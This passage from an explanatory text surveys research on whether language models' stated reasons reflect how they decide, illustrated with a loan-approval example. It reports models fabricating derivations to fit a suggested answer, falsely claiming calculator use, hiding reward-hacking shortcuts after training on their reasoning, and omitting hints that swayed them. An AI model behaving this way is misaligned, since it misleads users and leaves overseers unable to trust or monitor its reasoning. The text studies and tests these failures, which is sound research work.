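A model may also start from an answer and write steps that lead to it. Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude cannot calculate that cosine directly, and the prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote a derivation that gave the cosine as 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 is 4. The correct cosine is about 0.755. The attribution graph showed that the network had worked backwards to 0.8 from the 4 in the prompt and the coming multiplication by 5.

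To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and for 5, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the suggested answer, and the derivation changed to arrive at the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. It wrote 8 whatever the user had suggested, though with some second-guessing.

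Without a suggested answer, Claude sometimes gave a value for the cosine and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that Claude was probably guessing.

The derivation with the suggested answer put the reasons first, so the 0.8 was available to the model when it multiplied and may well have helped produce the final 4. Somebody who changed the 0.8 to 0.6 might therefore get a 3 and take this as evidence that the model had reasoned its way to the answer. But the derivation gives a false account of where the 0.8 came from. A loan officer who adds "I would turn this one down" to an application could have the same effect. The model might select weaknesses in the applicant's record that support a refusal, and then refuse her because of them.

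A model can select an ending before it writes the words that lead to it, even when nobody suggests one. Anthropic asked Claude for the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. If a model did the same in a loan decision, it would write the three sentences of assessment to fit a verdict it had already reached.

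### Penalising the model for what it writes

The causes so far arise without anyone trying to control the explanation. Developers can make the problem worse by training on the content of the reasoning, even though this seems an obvious way to discourage bad reasons.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates how such training affects reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

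The estimate comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

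If the 26 per cent rise refers to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Training on the reasoning therefore probably made the model mention its shortcuts less often, although the evidence comes from one small run.

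Barez and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work, in which developers made a monitor's judgement of the chain of thought part of the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they carried out the forbidden strategy. Training directly for faithfulness has worked somewhat better. Barez and colleagues describe one attempt in which researchers penalised inconsistencies in the reasoning, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that had not caused the answer.

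For a bank, the corresponding mistake would be to penalise the model whenever it mentions an applicant's district. The quickest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop mentioning the district without changing how it decides. The bank should instead penalise decisions that change with the district, and leave the reasoning alone so that it remains useful as evidence.

### People also invent reasons

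Psychologists have found something similar in people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everybody denied that position had mattered. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied what they called "choice blindness". People picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the time they did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down.

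Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand faithfulness from a language model even if people are held to a looser standard, though their reasons vary in strength. They point out that in critical fields one can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on a chain of thought without checking it this way. Loan officers do leave files that can be checked, but this is an argument for checking the model too. They add that people are not normally trained to separate what they think from what they say, whereas developers can train a model to do so, even by accident. This is a difference of degree, since most people learn early which reasons are acceptable to give, but the Google run shows how quickly training can have this effect on a model.

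Their remaining argument is that we may inspect a model's activations but, for legal and moral reasons, may not search a person's brain for the real reason behind an answer. This is the most important difference for a builder, although being allowed to inspect a model doesn't mean that a builder can always do it. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A bank could not do that for every refusal, but it could do it for a sample.

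### When the written steps do necessary work

In the examples so far, the model either did not need its written steps or could not solve the problem at all. There are also problems of intermediate difficulty, which a model can solve only by writing out steps.

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Whatever it works out without writing, it has to work out within that number of layers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, cite theoretical work showing that a standard model of fixed depth cannot solve problems in which the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the input. One such problem is to decide whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. For the row 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write the running result after each digit:

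odd, odd, even, odd

Each word needs only the previous word and the next digit, so the work per token stays small however long the row is. The text serves as a memory outside the network. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that pick up the latest interim result from the model's own text and carry it forward, for example from "Step 4" to "Step 5". Experiments on controlled arithmetic problems are consistent with this, since the models had not derived the answer when they finished reading the question and computed partial results while they wrote.

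Some researchers conclude that on hard problems the chain of thought is part of the computation rather than a report on a hidden one. A model that writes down a running total as it works cannot easily keep a different one elsewhere. This also makes the text useful for monitoring, because some misbehaviour takes planning that a model cannot do without writing. A monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the model writes down part of a harmful plan, even if the text is not a complete account of the model's reasoning.

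This argument is good, but it applies to fewer tasks than it first appears to. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out the steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. It lowered accuracy on some tasks and often made little difference on questions that depend on knowledge or common sense. The loan decision is probably one of those questions. A model can recognize that a debt ratio of 0.45 is high and that eight months is a short time in a job without keeping a running total, so the three sentences of assessment may well be unnecessary. Written steps would be much more likely to matter if the bank asked the model to add up repayments from 15 accounts with different interest rates.

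Generating extra tokens before answering can also help a model even when their content doesn't matter. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when they could first write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The extra tokens let the network do more computation. Models trained on corrupted reasoning have also performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. So if the reasons-first prompt improves accuracy, that doesn't prove that the model followed its stated reasons.

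Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful. They describe a weaker standard, a "causal" chain, in which every stated step contributed to the answer but other causes may be missing. They also distinguish misleading text, in which a model copies a hint and invents a derivation, from text that is incomplete but not false, in which it describes one real route to the answer and omits a shortcut it also used.

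An explanation can help someone who can check the conclusion, even if it does not describe how the model reached it. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can compare the textbook reasons with the patient's symptoms and decide whether the diagnosis holds. But the same text could hide a systematic error, since the model will also write textbook reasons when it copies from a case that only looks similar. The refused loan applicant is in a weaker position than the doctor, because she can check that her debts are as high as the letter states but not whether they are why the model refused her.

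## Testing by changing the input

A diagram of the data flow shows what information about a decision could reach an explanation module, but a builder has to experiment to find out whether the module's explanations are right. The easiest experiments only require submitting altered inputs and reading the outputs.

### Edit what the explanation names

An explanation that names a cause implies that the decision would change without it. The loan module printed the same chain for network A, which denies everyone in district D, and network B, which denies people who have both late payments and high debts. According to the chain, a denial requires both a poor payment record and a high debt burden, so cleaning the payment record should produce an approval. A builder can test this in four steps:

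1. Collect 100 denied applicants who received this chain.
2. Set their late payments to zero, correct any field that depends on them, such as a credit score, and leave everything else alone.
3. Submit the edited applications and count how many denials become approvals.
4. Resubmit the unedited applications as a control, because some models give different answers on different runs.

Trained networks follow rules like A's and B's only roughly, so suppose B reverses 90 of the 100 denials, A reverses 5 and the control reverses none. The chain passes for B and fails for A, although every applicant received the same text. The ten applicants B still denies should be examined, because something the chain omits was enough to deny them.

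A failure shows that the printed rule is wrong, but late payments may still have played a part. Network C, which denies a loan for either problem alone, would still deny all of these applicants because their debts are high. The builder should also try clearing the payments and the debts together. C would then approve everyone, while A would still deny nearly all of them.

A chain can pass this test even if it omits a field that the network uses. Suppose a fourth network denies only people in district D who have late payments, and all 100 applicants live in that district. Removing the late payments from their records reverses every denial, so the chain passes without mentioning the district. To catch the omission, the builder also has to edit fields that the chain does not mention, in this case by changing the applicants' district to E.

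*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies such checks to a system that sorts alerts about possible money laundering. The system must output a change that would alter its decision. With a language model that only retrieved evidence, the change altered the decision 41 per cent of the time, and adding counterfactual checks raised this to 58 per cent. A second score, for whether the model updates its reasons and citations after someone removes a key piece of evidence, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Builders should record the decision in that test too, because a narrator that only reads the file would also stop citing a removed document.

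### Edit what the explanation leaves out

Free text, unlike an application form, has no limited set of fields to edit, so in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the editor, to insert words that change the first network's answer. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the inserted words, the explanation fails the test.

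In one example, the network answered that a description of a musician in a black suit neither implied nor contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit". When the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs of self-explaining network on three datasets, using both the editor and random insertions. The worst result was for one design on a set of common-sense questions. Insertions changed 67 per cent of its answers, and the explanation omitted the inserted words in 88 per cent of those cases, or 59 per cent of all questions. On the other two datasets, the highest overall shares were 37 and 52 per cent.

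These figures do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The editor searches for failures, so a longer search may find more of them and a weak editor will find few. An inserted word may also shift the network's focus to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that cites that part could then be correct. The researchers expected this to be rare but did not investigate it.

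Their other test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. One network's answer was that people talking outside a building were not necessarily having a chat before work, and its explanation was that talking does not mean having a chat. But when the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first implied the second. On a dataset where the network has to pick the sentence that violates common sense, 23 to 40 per cent of explanations failed this test, depending on the design.

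For a denied loan, the builder would keep the late payments and the debt ratio, replace the other fields with values from approved applicants, and check whether the network still denies the loan. B would still deny it, but A would approve it because none of those applicants lives in district D.

Luo, Nahian and Guttag (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish explanations that omit an influential factor from those that cite a factor with no influence. To address omissions, they remove from the input everything the explanation does not cite as an influence, then run the model again. If the explanation cites only payments and debts, the second run excludes the district. This improved two measures of faithfulness on two datasets. However, the model may reach a different decision on the second run, and the new explanation applies to that decision.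 The method therefore suits a bank making a new decision better than one explaining a past refusal.

### Check that mentions follow effects

An explanation module can pass the insertion test by always repeating the entire input, because it then never omits an inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, address this by also counting edits that have little effect, which a good explanation should mention less often.

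They measure how far each edit shifts the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The score is the correlation, across many edits, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the edit. The older test recorded only whether the top answer changed. It could count an edit as effective for moving a probability from 49 to 51 per cent, but not for moving it from 1 to 49 per cent.

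The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. Explanations by Llama 2 70B, a language model, omitted 24 per cent of the insertions that changed its answers to common-sense questions and 29 per cent of those that changed its answers about pairs of sentences. By that measure, the common-sense explanations were better. But their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most insertions whether or not the insertions affected the answer.

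Some providers do not reveal a model's probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, propose a version that records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a builder makes 100 edits to loan applications, of which 20 change the decision, and compares two explanation modules:

| | Mentions among the 20 effective edits | Mentions among the 80 ineffective edits | Share of effective edits omitted | Correlation |
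|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 18 | 72 | 10% | 0 |
| Module 2 | 14 | 8 | 30% | 0.58 |

Module 1 omits less, but it mentions nine edits in ten regardless of their effect, so a mention carries no information. For module 2, the correlation is

(14 × 72 − 6 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 22 × 78) = 0.58.

The first product in the numerator combines the counts of the two kinds of correct result (effective edits mentioned and ineffective edits left out), and the second combines the counts of the two kinds of error. The numbers under the root are the totals of effective, ineffective, mentioned and unmentioned edits.

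This score also depends on how the builder picks the edits. If only 20 edits in 1,000 changed the decision, and module 2 still mentioned 70 per cent of the effective ones and 10 per cent of the rest, its correlation would fall to 0.27. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that does not depend on the share of edits that change the decision. They ask the model for both concise and comprehensive explanations, and calculate how well its mentions separate effective from ineffective edits across these levels of detail. In their tests of 75 language models, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure.

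*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as agreement between whether an edit changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions the edit. Reporting this agreement as a plain percentage would give a simpler but worse score. In the example above, a module that never mentioned any edit would score 80 per cent, because 80 of the 100 edits had no effect.

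Even with a good score, an edit that the explanation doesn't mention can be hard to interpret. Siegel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. At first, the model was almost certain that the text left this open. When they made the building "greyish", it became 94 per cent certain that he was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors. The explanation omits the word that changed the answer, but it is unclear what the model should have written about it. Perhaps the word made the model read the rest of the sentence differently.

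Builders can also check whether a faithfulness test works. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) produces deliberately bad explanations by withholding most of the information from the explanation generator, then checks whether a faithfulness measure scores them lower. For the loan module, the builder could supply only the word "deny" and have the module generate reasons from that. If these explanations score as well as the normal ones, the test is not measuring faithfulness.

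All these tests compare a text with the network's behaviour, so they cannot distinguish networks that behave identically, such as the feedback network and the simple chain described earlier. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), argue that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. That is a fair description, but testing for consistency is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

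### Add a hint and look for an admission

An experimenter can add a cue that is likely to sway the model instead of searching for influential words. Suppose a language model approves 200 loan applications. The bank then adds a note to each saying that the branch manager would turn the applicant down, and the model now denies 60 of them. If the model's output mentions the note as a reason in 15 of those 60 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent.

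The other 140 cases do not count, because an explanation need not mention a note that did not change the decision. The bank should also rerun the applications without the note to check whether any of the 60 decisions would have changed anyway.

Turpin and colleagues published an influential early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

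Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer, and Young counted a model as influenced only if it switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked.

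Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found acknowledgements in the chains of thought in 70 per cent of the influenced cases overall. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained little of this variation.

### What counts as an admission

In the companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied different judging methods to the same cases. In one, Young instructed Claude to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Another counted any phrase from a list, such as "the professor suggested", as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table shows the percentage of influenced cases in which each method found an acknowledgement.

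| Hint | Claude | Phrase list and panel |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The model chose the answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Tags in the question contain the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint produced the largest gap. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the phrase list and panel accepted a chain of thought that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. A model may note that the professor favours B, then appear to work the problem out and arrive at B anyway. The phrase list accepts this because the model mentioned the professor. Claude may reject it because the model presents its own argument as the reason. The choice of method also changes how the 12 models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the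 phrase list and panel, and seventh with Claude.

Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75 per cent of the time in Young's study, by Claude's count, and 39 per cent in the 2025 study. Young suggests the difference may be due to more explicit hints, changes to the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate, 20.7 per cent across 11 models tested in December 2025. GPT-5.2 acknowledged 2 per cent of hints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.5 per cent. But Mehta divided by all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint. In the loan example, a model that mentioned the manager's note only in those 15 cases would score 15 out of 200, or 7.5 per cent, instead of 25 per cent. Mehta's figure therefore measures how often models mention hints and can't be used to tell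 how often they conceal a hint's influence.

Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference in Mehta's study. Telling them to check for hints and report any they noticed raised the reporting rate to 100 per cent. In a separate control with no hints in the questions, models given this instruction still reported one 68 per cent of the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and made models more likely to follow the hints. A bank that tells its model to disclose every outside influence may therefore get disclosures about notes that do not exist.

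Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99 per cent of the replies following the standard prompt were yes. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and left them out. But the question suggests that there was a hint, and the model could reread the prompt before answering. Models also readily reported hints that were not there, so a yes is weak evidence about what influenced the earlier answer.

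Builders also have to decide which text to test. In a rough keyword count, Young found hints mentioned in about 87 per cent of chains of thought but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences. Either way, if an applicant receives only a refusal letter, a good score for the chain of thought is weak evidence that the letter includes what influenced the decision.

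### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of a network's computation has to leave things out, so an explanation may describe part of the reasoning correctly without mentioning the hint. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to mention at least 80 per cent of the hints that had changed their answers. They also offered two new pieces of evidence that this result overstates unfaithfulness.

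The first is a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer, and counted the c responses among these that mentioned the hint. For each question, the measure is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the chosen responses mentions the hint. When a Stanford professor supplied the hint, the average for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in a pattern of marked answers, extra attempts made little difference.

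Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign that the models often use the hint but do not always have room to mention it. The increase does not show this, because the measure rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If a model mentions it at random in one response in ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 81 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). They argue that the flat results for the other hints count against chance, but a model that almost never mentions a hint would also produce a flat line. In any case, a refused applicant gets only one explanation, so a mention somewhere in 16 responses may not reach them.

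The other evidence is stronger. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint but without mentioning it. They put these under the original question, without the hint, and measured how the probability of the hinted answer changed. With the professor hint, the probability rose by a statistically significant amount for all three small models on all three datasets. The hint had therefore shaped the text, and the text influenced the answer rather than merely accompanying it.

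But such text can still omit the main cause. The earlier model that criticised an applicant's debts mainly when the applicant lived in district D would pass this test without mentioning the district.

Their measurements also have a weakness. They report that the language model they used to detect mentions had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so most of the mentions it detected were wrong and it missed most real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated other checks using only chains with no hint-related words.

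Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They disagree with Zaman and Srivastava partly because the two groups define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include all the critical causes, and a hint that changed the answer is surely one of them. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether the reasoning in the text is real, which the hint test does not measure. If a bank has to tell applicants why it refused them, omitting the deciding factor is a failure whether or not it is called unfaithfulness. An engineer who wants to know whether the rest of the text is worth reading needs a different test.

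Hint tests may also stop working as models improve, because a model that ignores misleading hints produces no cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Young's models still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of trials on average. However, a builder who tests a more resistant model should report how many answers changed as well as the acknowledgement rate, because a rate based on six cases means little.

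### Predict the model with and without the explanation

To measure simulatability, the experimenter asks a person or another model to predict the decision model's outputs from its inputs, first without the explanations and then with them. The gain is the difference in accuracy. Without the first step, an explanation would get credit for decisions that were predictable from the inputs alone.

The gain can still be misleading, because an explanation may reveal the answer. The predictor can infer from "We refused the loan because the debt ratio is 0.45" that the output was "deny", whether or not the debt ratio mattered. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. Even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85 per cent of the time on common-sense questions and 97 per cent on sentence pairs.

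Their correction starts by giving the predictor the explanation without the input. If the predictor can name the output from the explanation alone, the explanation is leaking. Hase and colleagues calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two:

adjusted score = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 loan explanations leak the decision. They raise the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent, a gain of 18 points. The other 100 lower it from 80 to 60 per cent, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain is 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 20 = 14.2 points. The adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is ½(18 − 20) = −1 point. It is negative because the explanations that did not leak the decision lowered accuracy by more than the others raised it.

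One design that Hase and colleagues tested behaved like this. A predictor given the design's explanations correctly predicted 94 per cent of the design's outputs on sentence pairs, but the adjusted score was −16 points. The explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor. Paid raters would not have detected the problem, because leakage predicted their ratings better than any other factor the researchers examined.

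The correction is only partial because the predictor can still get the answer from the explanation in the leaking group, which counts for half the score however few explanations it contains. The predictor in these experiments was a small language model, and its scores on individual examples correlated only moderately with the scores the researchers got when they made the predictions themselves.

### Predicting a different case

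Leakage matters much less if the predictor is given the original answer and has to predict the answer for a different case. Mayne and colleagues used this design to test 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. The predictor received that decision and then predicted the model's decision about another patient who differed in at most two characteristics, once without the explanation and once with it.

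The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The second case came from real records where possible, which avoids the contradictory inputs that artificial edits can produce. They averaged the results of five predictor models and expressed the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

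If explanations raise accuracy from 75 to 83 per cent, the normalised gain, or the share of the predictor's errors they correct, is 0.08/0.25, which is 32 per cent. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11 to 37 per cent. A related study by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested both people and language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

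In the loan example, the chain would score well on this test only if it helped predict the network's decisions. A predictor who reads about payments and debts will expect the bank to approve an otherwise identical applicant with a clean record. If both applicants live in district D, that prediction is correct for network B and wrong for network A.

Explanations improved predictions on average, but for 6 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The normalised gain was only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes.

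Any sensible explanation might help, so the gain alone does not show that a model described its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain, in per cent, with each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
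| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is the best evidence here that self-explanations are more than narration, but the advantage is small. The substitute explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no information about how the original model reached its answer. Different language models probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so an explanation of one will often fit another.

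A builder can run the same comparison on a loan module by having a separate language model write explanations from only the application and the decision. If the module's explanations predict the network's other decisions no better than the separate model's do, the comparison gives no evidence that access to the network improves the module's explanations.

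## Testing by changing the explanation or the network

When a language model writes its reasons before its answer, an experimenter can edit the reasons as well as the input. If editing the reasons changes the answer, the answer depends on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and many later studies reuse them.

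### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

In *early answering*, researchers cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and ask the model for an answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence, the rest of the chain probably did not produce it. To score a task, they plot how often the early answer matches the final one against how much of the chain was kept, then take the area over the curve. If the match rate averages 80 per cent across the cuts, the area is 0.20. A larger area means the answer depends more on the chain.

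In the *adding mistakes* test, another language model puts an error into one sentence of the chain, and the tested model continues from there. The score is again an area over the curve. In one example, the original chain takes 24 per cent of 30 per cent and gets 7.2 per cent. With the 24 changed to 20, the model calculates 6 per cent, which is not among the options, and chooses 4.67 per cent.

*Paraphrasing* rewords the start of the chain. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would not notice. *Filler tokens* replace the whole chain with dots. If the dots raise accuracy, the benefit comes from extra computation, not from the stated reasons.

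The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. For algebra problems, the areas were 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for added mistakes, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 for easy science questions. The text could also influence answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the early-answering area was the second highest. Paraphrasing made little difference. Filler brought no gain, unlike the dots in the experiments that Barez and colleagues describe. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, perhaps because the largest model could more often answer without the text.

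The text may be true even when the area is small, because a model may reach an answer first and then correctly describe how it got there. Lanham and colleagues accept this and present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

### Results from newer models

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran the simplest version of early answering, with no chain, on 100 school mathematics problems. The answer differed from the one given after reasoning in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2, 44 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. When Mehta drew five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89 per cent, and with 20 chains it was 66 per cent. Mehta attributes the increase to overthinking, but the model writes each chain separately, so drawing more of them should not change how much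 any one chain matters. A measurement fault seems more likely, and the other figures are weak evidence too.

Larger experiments confirm that the effect of cutting a reasoning chain depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes experiments that cut short chains from eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks. On simple tasks, most of the text that came after the answer seemed settled was padding. On tasks that needed more computation, cutting at that point removed steps the model still needed. A builder should therefore run the test on loan applications rather than rely on a score from mathematics.

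### When the edit causes the result

Many chains end by stating the answer, and a model may simply copy it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers kept every reasoning step correct but changed the answer in the last sentence. Mistral-7B, which was right every time with intact chains, gave the false answer 98 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48 per cent of the time. Early answering removes the stated answer along with the reasoning, so a model's answer may change only because it has no answer to copy. Builders should delete the line stating the decision from both the original and the altered chain before comparing them.

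Accidentally cutting off a model's reasoning can be just as misleading. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning appeared to reduce a model's errors when responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. The error rate was 45 to 95 per cent, depending on the condition, but 31 of the 35 responses without a definite answer had run out of tokens mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the error rate was 85 to 100 per cent and the apparent benefit disappeared.

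The mistake test also penalises good reasoning. If a model corrects the inserted error, its answer stays the same, and the test counts the reasoning text as irrelevant. *CRoS* (2026) examined the effects of using such scores as training rewards. Rewarding sensitivity to mistakes reduced the share of chains containing self-correction to 12 per cent, from 18 per cent with training on correct answers alone. Rewarding sensitivity to truncation cut the average chain from 1,890 tokens to about 350 or fewer, and the shortened chains often failed to derive the answer.

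A more general objection is that edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that cutting an explanation can leave incomplete or nonsensical sentences. The model's confidence may then fall because the input is strange rather than because a reason is missing. A builder can check for this by also making an equally odd edit to an irrelevant sentence. If that edit changes as many decisions, the test is measuring how the model responds to strange text.

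*CASE* (2026) combines two edits that leave complete text in place. One replaces the chain with one that argues differently, and the other changes the input while keeping the chain fixed. For a loan, the builder would keep three sentences about debts and change the applicant's district from D to E. If the denial disappears, the district affects the decision without going through the text. But this test would miss the model described earlier that wrote critical sentences mainly for people in district D, because keeping those sentences fixed also preserves the district's influence.

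### Making the model unlearn a step

Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights, so the model may reconstruct what is missing. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the weights. Their test works as follows:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program splits it into sentences.
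2. For each sentence, the researchers train a separate copy of the model to find that sentence less probable, while limiting changes to how it handles other text.
3. Each copy answers the original question without writing any reasoning.

Let y be the original answer and yᵢ the answer from the copy that unlearned sentence i. The chain passes if yᵢ ≠ y for at least one i. A graded version measures how much unlearning each sentence lowers the probability of y.

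The researchers also checked that the training did not simply damage the model. Across four small models and four datasets, the copies matched the original models' answers on about 95 per cent or more of the other questions, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

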